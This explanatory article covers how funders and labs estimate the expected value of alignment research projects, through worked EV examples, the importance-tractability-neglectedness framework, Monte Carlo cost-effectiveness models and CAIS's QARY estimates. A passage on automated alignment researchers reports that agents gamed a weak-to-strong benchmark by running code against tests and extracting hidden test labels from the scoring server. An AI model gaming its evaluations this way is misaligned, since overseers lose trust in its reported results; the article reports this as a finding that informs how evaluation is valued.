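# Estimating the expected value of alignment research projects before they run

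## What does it mean to value a research project before it runs?

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that such systems should avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight and control. An experimenter might train a small model to stop flattering its users and then measure whether it has stopped, while a theorist might ask what researchers should measure. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) calls these empirical and conceptual research, and treats the engineering work of making a particular system better aligned as a separate type.

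More people want to do alignment research than funders can pay for. In the first round of its grant programme, the Alignment Project, UK AISI received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Each project had to address one of two questions in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they attempt to, or how to design AI systems that don't attempt such actions. The institute assessed every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. Shortlisted applicants then worked on their theory of change (an account of how the results would lead to safer AI), execution plan and budget, and expert reviewers and a moderation board read the full proposals. At every stage, the assessors had to judge projects before there were any results, using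 the proposed work, its budget and what they knew about the applicants and the field.

Funders are the most visible group choosing between research projects. MATS, a research training programme, says on its page *Coefficient Giving* that a trainee on that philanthropic funder's technical AI safety team processes incoming proposals and writes assessments of their importance, neglectedness and tractability. A laboratory lead faces the same problem when dividing processors and staff among teams, and so does a researcher deciding what to do with the next three months. AI agents, language models that can run code and act over many steps, now often pick their own next experiment, but they do not yet seem to control research budgets. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment by the evaluation group METR, which looked at agents inside four frontier laboratories and saw no sign that any of the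 four let agents decide its research agenda or budget.

### The terms

A *prior estimate* is a judgement, made before a project runs, of its value or its chance of success. The quantity of interest is usually the project's *expected value*, which is calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding the results.

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the list of outcomes has to be complete, including dull ones. The values need a common scale, but any unit works, since doubling every value doesn't change any comparison. Values can also be negative, because some safety results speed up the development of more capable AI. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives the canonical example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Leaving out an outcome like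 this makes the estimate too high.

A funder who considered only expected value would tend to prefer the biggest projects. *Value per unit of resource* corrects for this by dividing a project's expected value by the amount it uses of some limited resource, such as money, compute or expert time. An error in either estimate carries over to the ratio and to any ranking based on it.

Estimates can be judged on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell better projects from worse ones, whatever the scale of the estimates. If three in ten of a funder's projects succeed, a reviewer who gives every proposal a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the funder choose. Suppose a second reviewer gives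 90% to every project that succeeds and 80% to every one that fails. Her estimates are far too high, but a funder who followed her ranking would never back a failure ahead of a success. Her estimates can mislead the funder only when the funder uses the numbers themselves, for instance to decide whether a risky project beats a safe one with a smaller payoff.

### Two projects and two scarce resources

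An invented project, A, has a 30% chance of producing a working method worth 100 units, a 50% chance of an informative failure worth 10, and a 20% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 35. It needs 2,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the processors that train AI models) and three weeks of a senior researcher's time. Project B has an expected value of 20 and needs 500 GPU-hours and four weeks of a senior researcher's time.

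| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 35 | 20 |
| GPU-hours | 2,000 | 500 |
| Senior researcher-weeks | 3 | 4 |
| Value per 1,000 GPU-hours | 17.5 | 40 |
| Value per researcher-week | 11.7 | 5 |

B gives more value per GPU-hour, and A gives more per researcher-week. A laboratory with 2,000 GPU-hours and researchers to spare could run A for 35 units of value, or four projects like B for 80. With twelve researcher-weeks and compute to spare, it could run four projects like A for 140, or three like B for 60. If both resources are scarce, the ranking depends on how many GPU-hours a researcher-week is worth. If that number is *w*, A uses the equivalent of 2,000 + 3*w* GPU-hours and B uses 500 + 4*w*, and the two give equal value per GPU-hour equivalent when *w* is about 281. A laboratory that would give up 500 GPU-hours to save a senior researcher one week should therefore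 prefer A, while one that would give up only 100 should prefer B.

Such rates are rarely explicit. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* offers grantees between £50,000 and £1 million, along with computing credits and time with its own alignment experts, and these are hard to convert into one another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a rare attempt to elicit such rates by asking researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. This suggests that these researchers could spare staff a little more easily than compute, but hypothetical answers to two separate questions are weak evidence for an exchange rate.

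The informative failure supplies 5 of project A's 35 units. Kanke has some evidence that failures can be informative, though it comes from language-processing research, not alignment. Six language models proposed 415 small experiments, each with a threshold for its result to pass, and separate agents attempted all of them. Reviewers judged the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis, and inconclusive in a fifth of the sound ones that passed. The reviewers were also language models, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the chance that a project "succeeds" is clearly a poor measure of its value. A failure is also useful only to people who hear of it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that researchers typically publish their final successes and leave out promising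 ideas that did not work. If project A's failure goes unpublished, it is worth less than the 10 units assigned to it.

### Agents that propose faster than anyone can check

Wen and colleagues describe a field with far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. The usual response to such a shortage is to estimate each project's value before running it. This has become more pressing now that AI agents can produce proposals, and run many of them, faster than people can check the results. The clearest example is Anthropic's work on *automated alignment researchers*.

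In the first experiment, nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one. People may one day face a similar problem in supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it matches a copy trained on the true answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000.

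In the work by Wen and colleagues, advance estimates were poor, both Claude's and the researchers' own. In development runs, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas beforehand, and the agents made much less progress than when they began from a vague direction and worked out ideas as they went. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and committing to them used up compute that the agents would otherwise have moved elsewhere at the first bad signs. The researchers did not repeat this comparison at full scale. They also underestimated the agents, which succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail.

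By August 2026 there were far more proposals than one person could follow. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (going along with a user's stated belief instead of the truth). At each step, an agent read the results so far, ranked a few candidate methods, wrote up its first choice and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. Across all runs the agents produced 1,601 methods, far too many for anyone to check by rerunning them. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for the study's human researchers.

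Running every project instead of estimating its value first is hard to fault when trials are cheap and their scores are trustworthy. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that volume might compensate for a lack of *research taste*, the skill of choosing problems and experiments and of interpreting results. In Kanke's study, a single agent's five experiments cost about $15 in all, from proposal to rerun. That is about $3 each, which would pay a researcher earning $150 an hour for a little over a minute, too little time to form a useful opinion of a proposal.

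The case for running everything weakens as trials get longer. Yueh-Han and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, and may take many long runs to observe reliably. The case weakens further when a person has to check the score. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents raised the score without solving the problem. On a coding task, they ran the code against tests to learn the right answers. They also extracted hidden test labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it detected, and thinks evaluation could replace the supply of ideas as the core bottleneck in alignment research. If so, a week of work from someone who can tell a real result from a trick becomes more valuable relative to a GPU-hour. That favours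 project A over project B, unless the agents' own experiments use up the available GPUs first.

### Why alignment projects are hard to value

Anthropic deliberately chose the weak-to-strong problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and grants that most alignment problems are much less neat. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) observe in *TASTE* that detecting deception, for example, depends on correctly attributing beliefs and intentions to a model. No test settles whether such an attribution is right. They instead judge proposals by the preferences of experienced researchers, who often disagree. Anthropic treats benchmark scores as proxies for real-world misalignment, and some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. The 100 in project A's sum is therefore a judgement, and two careful people could write 30 and 300 there with no experiment to settle which is right.

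The gap is widest for conceptual work, which Cotton-Barratt says lacks any verifiable signal of progress. He counts the design of benchmarks and metrics as conceptual work, so a funder who ranks projects by measurable gains will tend to pass over projects that develop the tools for measuring them.

Much of the benefit also depends on systems that do not exist yet. frmsaul lists whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models among the questions that are hard to quantify. The evidence so far is mixed. When Wen and colleagues moved one of the agents' leading methods from small open models to Claude Sonnet 4, it gained half a point, which was within the noise, though they suspect that their single, simple attempt was partly to blame. The methods that Yueh-Han and colleagues tested did carry over to models up to 4.7 times larger, which is encouraging but only a modest test of whether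 they would work on a new generation of systems. Small trials can also mislead in the opposite direction. Some approaches mostly failed on small models because the models were too weak to use them, and might work on stronger ones. Suppose that project A's working method has an even chance of still working on later models, and is otherwise worth no more than an informative failure. A's expected value then drops from 35 to 21.5, close to B's, with every other number unchanged.

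A project's expected value also depends on whether someone else would do the work anyway. Cotton-Barratt sees little reason to hurry the automation of empirical alignment research, because the capabilities it needs overlap very heavily with those needed to automate AI research in general, which is coming regardless. The same issue applies to single projects, and agents may be especially likely to duplicate work because they converge on similar ideas. In Yueh-Han and colleagues' runs on sycophancy, 98% of the methods used one published technique. In Kanke's study, 44% of the proposed experiments matched a list of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the source paper alone. To estimate what a grant adds, a funder has to subtract what would have happened without it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that another group would carry out project A anyway, and getting the result sooner has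 no benefit. Funding A then adds only 14 of its 35 units, or 4.7 per researcher-week. If nobody else would take on project B, it adds more than A per unit of both resources.

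## What can importance, tractability and neglectedness scores say about a project?

Estimating what project A would add required a probability and a value for each outcome, and a guess at what other groups would do. A funder with 800 applications can't easily do that for each one, and someone choosing between research areas may have no specific projects to assess. Many instead start with importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN). *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) explains how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, uses these factors. They matter only as proxies for expected cost-effectiveness in areas where a direct estimate is too difficult or error-prone.

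### From three factors to good done per dollar

Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved. Tractability is the share solved per proportional increase in resources, and neglectedness is the proportional increase that one extra dollar brings. When a funder multiplies the three, the middle units cancel:

(good done / share solved) × (share solved / proportional increase) × (proportional increase / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

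Any other limited resource, such as researcher-hours, can replace dollars. The two invented research areas below differ only in how much money people have already spent on them.

| | Area with $2M | Area with $20M |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving the whole problem | 10,000 units | 10,000 units |
| Share solved by doubling resources | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of doubling resources | $2M | $20M |
| Average value per extra $1M | 500 units | 50 units |

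The framework began as an informal checklist. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits Coefficient Giving with creating it, and Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* draws on articles from 2012 and 2018. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, developed the quantified version with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. This version replaced a qualitative tractability score with the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*.

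80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, so that the scores can be added. Its staff are reasonably confident that one problem beats another when the totals differ by four points or more, and treat a difference of three points or fewer, which is a factor of up to about 32, as a close call. Most funders choosing between two decent alignment proposals would like to know which was three times better, but a threefold difference is only about one point, well within the range the staff treat as a close call.

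### Why a dollar does less in a crowded area

The tenfold gap in the table depends on each doubling of resources solving the same share of the problem, wherever it starts. If S is the share solved, R is the resources spent so far, and *k* and *c* are constants, this means

S = *k* ln R + *c*

and an extra dollar solves dS/dR = *k*/R of the problem. Marginal value therefore falls as one over the resources already spent. A dollar in a $20M area does a tenth of what it does in an otherwise equal $2M area.

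80,000 Hours expects diminishing returns because people take the best opportunities first. That explains why returns diminish, but not why they would be logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt collects some evidence for logarithmic returns, all from outside alignment. Nicholas Rescher found that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries grew linearly over time while resources grew exponentially, as it would if returns were logarithmic. The number of new drugs approved in the US showed a similar pattern, although other factors may have contributed.

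The evidence for logarithmic returns is weaker in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. It found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in new ones. With square-root returns, a dollar added to the $20M area achieves about a third as much as one added to the $2M area, rather than the tenth implied by logarithmic returns. Alignment is a young field, so a third may be the better estimate, though Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well the number of first-rate contributors tracks progress.

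### Problems of unknown difficulty

Many alignment problems might pay off only once someone solves them. Cotton-Barratt shows that work on such problems still has smooth expected returns when their difficulty is unknown. Suppose that spending D solves a problem completely, that spending any less achieves nothing, and that nobody knows D even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test of such ignorance, he suggests that no range from X to 10X should contain more than 30% of the probability.

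He then approximates these beliefs by spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from a lower limit *x* to an upper limit *y*. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches *z* is

ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

and each doubling within the range adds the same amount to it. Once people have spent *z* without success, they know that D is larger than *z*, and the chance that the next dollar solves the problem becomes 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*z*)). The key term is again one over the resources already spent.

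If researchers have spent $2 million on a problem and are sure that solving it would take no more than $2 billion, doubling their spending gives them a chance of ln 2 / ln 1,000, or 10%, of solving it. If their upper limit is a thousand times too low, the chance falls only to 5%. The chance depends on the logarithm of the upper limit, so even a huge mistake about the difficulty has a small effect on it.

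This is also why tractability tends to vary less than the other factors. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, takes as a baseline a 10% chance of solving a problem with each doubling of resources. If the problem were ten times more tractable, one doubling would solve it. If it were ten times less tractable, even a thousand times the resources would give only a 10% chance, and Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that. Coefficient Giving has reduced the weight it puts on tractability because it found tractability hard to assess. A cause that looks hopeless may look tractable a few years later.

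Someone else may solve the problem later, so Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, converts a chance of success into a value by counting the benefit of getting the solution sooner. For a single funder, an extra dollar is worth *k*B/*z*, where B is the benefit of having the solution one year earlier and *z* is the spending to date. The constant *k* equals *p*/ln(*y*/*z*), where *p* is the chance of success before spending reaches *y*. B corresponds to importance, 1/*z* to neglectedness and *k* to tractability. Cotton-Barratt did not set out to reproduce these three factors, and he takes the match as some evidence that the framework is robust. The evidence is modest, because the 1/*z* comes directly from his assumption about difficulty.

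When other funders also contribute, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by one year divided by the field's annual budget in dollars, so the annual budget replaces *z* in the formula. Cotton-Barratt applies this to nuclear fusion, assuming an annual budget of $5 billion, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total resources have grown a hundredfold. An extra dollar then returns 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22. He offers such figures as starting points and expects the modelling assumptions to add an error of perhaps a factor of two or three in most cases.

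### When past spending is a poor guide

The logarithm describes what to expect when people know very little about a problem, and it can be badly wrong when they know more. A commenter on Kwa's post gives the example of a COVID vaccine. The problem was completely neglected when the disease emerged, because nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. But doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference.

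Some alignment experiments have a similar threshold. If a test needs a model of a certain size, a grant that pays for half the training run may buy nothing. In that case, returns increase up to the threshold. 80,000 Hours thinks that increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problem areas. If so, the rule is less reliable when applied to a single team.

Other problems have roughly constant returns. Kwa's example is a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where each truckload costs about the same to remove. For such problems, he suggests ignoring past spending and directly estimating the share solved per dollar. People also have good reason to neglect problems that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation.

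If a problem is solved only once spending reaches some threshold, a grant can look decisive when it probably isn't. finm (2024) warns in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* that the less certain people are about how much effort a problem needs, the less likely their own contribution is to decide whether it gets solved. Suppose a field has spent $20M on an unsolved problem. If the funder knows that the solution will cost between $20M and $22M in total, with every figure equally likely, the next $1M has a 50% chance of finding it. If the total could be anything from $20M to $20 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely, the chance is 0.7%. A funder who uses a single best guess of the difficulty could easily misjudge the chance of success by that much.

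### Objections and replies

Sacha Cooper's *Against neglectedness* first objects to the algebra. Since the middle terms cancel, Cooper argues, their real values make no difference, and one could just as well multiply and divide by any other quantity. Kwa, answering a related doubt about his own post, says that the choice of factors is arbitrary and that people use these three because they have intuitive meanings. The proportional increase is also undefined for a problem that nobody has worked on. 80,000 Hours avoids dividing by zero by assuming that every problem already receives at least $1 million, unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Cooper is right that the identity proves nothing by itself. It is useful only if people can estimate the parts better than the whole, which is most plausible where returns are close to logarithmic.

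Cooper's second objection concerns problems that yield almost all their value when they are fully solved. One example is alignment, if any imperfection in an AI system's goals could still be disastrous. If such a problem takes a fixed amount of work, every hour contributes equally and diminishing returns are irrelevant. For these cases, 80,000 Hours gives a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same score as a certainty of solving 10% of it. Cooper's argument works when the amount of work is known, but under Cotton-Barratt's assumptions, where it is unknown, an all-or-nothing problem still gives logarithmic returns in expectation. Alignment researchers seem much closer to the situation Cotton-Barratt assumes.

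The essay also argues that a few people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems, so the fit between a person and a problem can matter far more than how crowded the problem is. 80,000 Hours replied that its framework already lets personal fit change a score by up to a factor of 100. An adjustment that large makes it hard to rank research areas without looking at who will do the research.

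The scores also depend on where one draws the boundary of a problem, a weakness 80,000 Hours points out. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. People can also easily use one boundary for importance and another for neglectedness. An applicant might claim the benefits of making AI systems honest in general, but count only the money spent on projects with "honesty" in the title. 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort as spending, and lowers the tractability score to account for indirect effort. A funder who doesn't make that adjustment will think almost every problem is neglected.

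### Scores for 105 research areas

For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 specialists did so. They chose the broad categories that matched their expertise and could skip any area they didn't know well.

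Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an additional $10 million over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

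Raters were not asked about neglectedness. The tractability statement may still capture some of it, because an extra $10 million should do less in a crowded area, and raters who took the wording literally would allow for that. If they did, multiplying the importance and tractability ratings is closer to Kwa's shortcut for the rubbish pile than to the full three-factor product.

The table gives the five highest scores, along with the area that received the most ratings, which came sixth. The number of raters is in brackets.

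| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
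| Evaluating cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting and addressing unmeasured or latent capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The top area's perfect score for importance came from three people. If one of them had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have come third, and if they had answered "neutral", sixth. O'Brien and colleagues removed 29 areas with two or fewer ratings on either statement, but three ratings is still very few. Different people also rated different areas, so one area could rank above another because its raters were more generous, even if nobody had compared the two. The researchers mainly invited people who had published in these areas, and they could not check whether respondents favoured their own because the answers were anonymous.

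The order within the table therefore means little, and O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional. The general preference for evaluation and monitoring is more believable, since nine of the top 15 areas involve one or the other. Even so, the question's wording helped these areas, because asking for measurable advancements within two years favors work whose progress is easy to measure and puts conceptual alignment work at a disadvantage. Eight people rated eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to get a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer. They gave it 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability.

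The promise score also can't show large differences in value. A rater who thinks one area would prevent a hundred times more harm than another may still "strongly agree" with both importance statements. The top 15 scores run from 17 to 21.25, but this doesn't mean that the first area reduces risk by 25% more per dollar than the fifteenth. 80,000 Hours' scale instead exaggerates differences. Its scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, which 80,000 Hours doesn't believe.

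Other specialists have found a similar gap between what matters most and what a modest budget can achieve. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* presents an agenda that the company wrote with RAND and other organisations, drawing on more than 20 experts. The most cost-effective priorities were shared resources, assessment protocols and practices for responding to incidents. The most important ones tended to need large-scale action by institutions or governments, or deep technical research, and many were also among the hardest to carry out. One example of such research is making confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it, practical for wide use. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents rated confidential computing 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability, and the researchers recommend spending more than $10 million on it over two to five years.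 A small funder and a government could reasonably use the same ratings to choose projects from opposite ends of the list.

### From an area to a single project

Coefficient Giving applies its three criteria to individual grants as well as to causes, but the definitions need to change. It makes little sense to ask what share of a three-month experiment a doubling of resources would solve. For a project, tractability becomes the chance of success, and neglectedness becomes the chance that nobody else does the work. If V is the value of success, *p* the chance of success, *q* the chance that nobody else does the work and C the cost, then

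value added per dollar = V × *p* × *q* / C

For project A, V is 100, *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.4, so the value added is 12 units. The earlier calculation gave 14 because it listed every outcome, including the informative failure, which adds 2 units. Using a single chance of success leaves that outcome out.

Treating *q* as all or nothing also undervalues A if the other group would take longer. Suppose the result would be useful for ten years, with equal value in each, and the other group would produce it two years later. Funding A then adds a fifth of the value even if the other group would have done the work. The multiplier rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, and A adds 18.2 of its 35 units, against 14 before. Delay is probably the more common case, as Cotton-Barratt argues, and it matters more if people need the result by a deadline.

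Other people's spending on the area no longer appears in the formula, but it is still evidence about *p* and *q*, because a crowded area has more groups that might run the same experiment and perhaps fewer easy experiments left. A reviewer who lowers *q* for that reason and then marks the proposal down again because the area is crowded counts the same fact twice. Even an uncrowded area can contain a project that three groups have already started.

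The area's importance score is no substitute for V either. A project on deception detection might produce a dataset that nobody uses, even though solving the whole problem might be enormously valuable. To estimate V from the importance score, a funder needs to know how much of the problem the project would solve if it worked, and how many people would act on the result. Careful people can still disagree about V by a factor of ten, which would outweigh most differences in *p* and *q* between serious proposals.

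## How is a cost-effectiveness model of a research project built?

Much of the disagreement about V, the value of a project's success, comes from guessing it in one go. A *cost-effectiveness model* splits it into steps that people can estimate and dispute separately. For a technical alignment project, the method has to work, developers have to use it, and their using it has to make AI systems safer. A simple model multiplies these steps by the share of the benefit that would not have happened anyway, subtracts any harm, and divides by the cost:

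net benefit per dollar = (T × A × R × N − H) / C

T is the chance of technical success, A is the chance that developers adopt the method if it works, and R is the reduction in risk if they do. N is the share of that reduction that would not have happened without the project. H is the expected harm, for instance from speeding up the development of more capable AI. C is the cost.

Project A adds 12 units of value if success is worth 100. Suppose the 100 comes from a 25% chance that developers adopt the method and a benefit of 400 units if they do. The added value is still 0.3 × 0.25 × 400 × 0.4 = 12 units, but a funder who doubts that developers would accept a slower model can now challenge the 25%. If the expected harm is 4 units and the project costs $100,000, the net benefit is 8 units, or 80 per $1 million. The modeller calculates a separate product for any other useful outcome, such as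 an informative failure, and adds it to the total before dividing by the cost.

The funder should estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. Developers probably adopt few alignment methods, but they adopt a larger share of the ones that work, and A should be that larger share. Errors in T, A, R and N can make the benefit too large or too small, but only the harm term, H, can make a project's expected value negative. If H were 12 instead of 4, project A would be worth nothing. H should include only harm that the project adds, so if another group would have done the same damage anyway, the funder should reduce H as well as the benefit.

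### Where the inputs come from

FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, tried to estimate T, A and N together. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes how it ran the tool on 18 AI safety proposals that were open for funding at the end of July 2026. For each proposal, the tool forecast the chance that outsiders would make some costly, publicly documented use of the work by the end of 2028 if the project received no grant, a partial grant or the full amount requested. The no-grant forecast allows for other donors stepping in, so the increase from that forecast to the full-funding one is the donor's effect. The success rate of funded projects would overstate this effect, because donors pick projects that already look promising.

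For Transluce, a research group, the forecast chance that two frontier laboratories or safety institutes would document its tools in official evaluations rose from 21% to 31% with a grant of $1.96 million. For another group, Timaeus, the chance that two outside safety groups would use or extend its methods rose from 46% to 49% with $589,000. Both gains come to about 5 percentage points per $1 million. The twelfth AI Safety Camp gained 10 points from $50,000, or 200 points per $1 million. The outcomes are not equally valuable, so ranking the groups also requires an estimate of R for each. The forecasts are untested, since most of the deadlines are still two years away.

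R has the least evidence behind it. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) is a university student's calculator for comparing careers. It assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5% of its current level. The figure comes from a comment on an internet forum. The student found no measurement of this effect and says nobody can currently settle the question.

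Many modellers leave out H, as the student did. One commenter objected that past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development, and that work on current models may crowd out more important long-term work. A comment on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* adds that the field can give decision-makers a false sense of safety and draw people into capabilities research. The research organisation Rethink Priorities does ask users about harm in its cost-effectiveness tool. Another commenter on the student's calculator lists the tool's default settings for a small AI misalignment project: a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good. The defaults also assume that a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one, so harm cancels about 13% of the expected benefit. If bad effects were as large as good ones, harm would cancel about 43%.

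### How uncertainty compounds

Nobody knows these inputs precisely, so modellers often enter a range for each. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution, and its middle 90% is the 90% interval. Rethink Priorities' tool works this way, using distributions the user supplies. Squiggle, a programming language from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, makes it easy to build such a model from scratch. Typing "3 to 30" produces a distribution with 90% of its probability between 3 and 30. For positive numbers like these, the distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

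Suppose a model multiplies five independent lognormal factors, each with a 90% interval whose top is ten times its bottom. The logarithms of the factors add up, and so do the variances of those logarithms. The width of the interval, in powers of ten, therefore grows with the square root of the number of factors:

10^√5 ≈ 172

The upper end of the product's interval is about 170 times the lower end. Multiplying the five low ends together and the five high ends together would give a 100,000-fold range, which is far too wide because the factors are rarely all low or all high at once.

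The product is also very lopsided, with a mean 3.4 times its median. If the median is 10 units, the mean is 34 and the 90% interval runs from about 0.8 to 130. Only 22% of draws exceed the mean, and the top 5% of draws account for nearly half of the mean. A modeller who multiplies five median guesses gets 10 units instead of the expected value of 34. If the factors are independent, multiplying their means gives the expected value without simulation.

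The factors often aren't independent. Someone who expects today's methods to carry over to future systems will probably give higher estimates for T, A and R together. If the logarithms of every pair of factors have a correlation of 0.3, the interval widens to about 2,100-fold and the mean rises to 15 times the median. Factors that are probabilities need another adjustment, because they can't exceed 1 but values drawn from a lognormal distribution can.

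### The Center for AI Safety's models

The most detailed public models of this kind estimate the value of programmes that produce research, rather than of single projects. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, commissioned them and published the results and code in 2023. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers courses, groups and stipends for students, and other models cover events for professional researchers.

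CAIS measures benefit in *quality-adjusted research years* (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community who is at peak productivity. The scientist works on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs that someone has crafted to fool them. For each participant,

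QARYs = *s* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *k*(*t*) d*t*

where *s* is the weight for the type of researcher and *a* is ability. Inside the integral, which covers 60 years, *h* is the share of working time that goes to research, *r* is the relevance of the topic, *p* is productivity compared with the person's peak, *d* is a discount for later work, and *k* is the chance that the person is still in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it, and CAIS divides this by the expected cost.

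In the simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 scientists who would otherwise each spend 60 years on topics with no relevance to safety. It raises the relevance of their work to 0.01, one hundredth that of adversarial robustness. With every other factor set to 1, each scientist adds 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs, so the programme produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

For real programmes, CAIS counts a professor as ten scientists and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. It discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, reasoning that early work in a fast-growing field attracts more people to the field. The table gives the results, including two hypothetical events and two baselines in which a researcher is paid directly. Trojans are hidden behaviours in a model that a particular input triggers, and NeurIPS is a large machine learning conference.

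| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Prize for research on power aversion (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Cheaper NeurIPS workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
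| Baseline: a scientist studies trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: a PhD student studies trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

One year of a scientist's work can come to 84 QARYs because CAIS assumes that the scientist has ten times the average ability and that trojans are ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these gives 100, and small deductions for time and productivity reduce this to 84. The PhD student has the same ability and works on the same topic, but counts as a tenth of a scientist, is about half as productive as at the peak of a career, and does much of the work years later.

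### Why a social beat a competition

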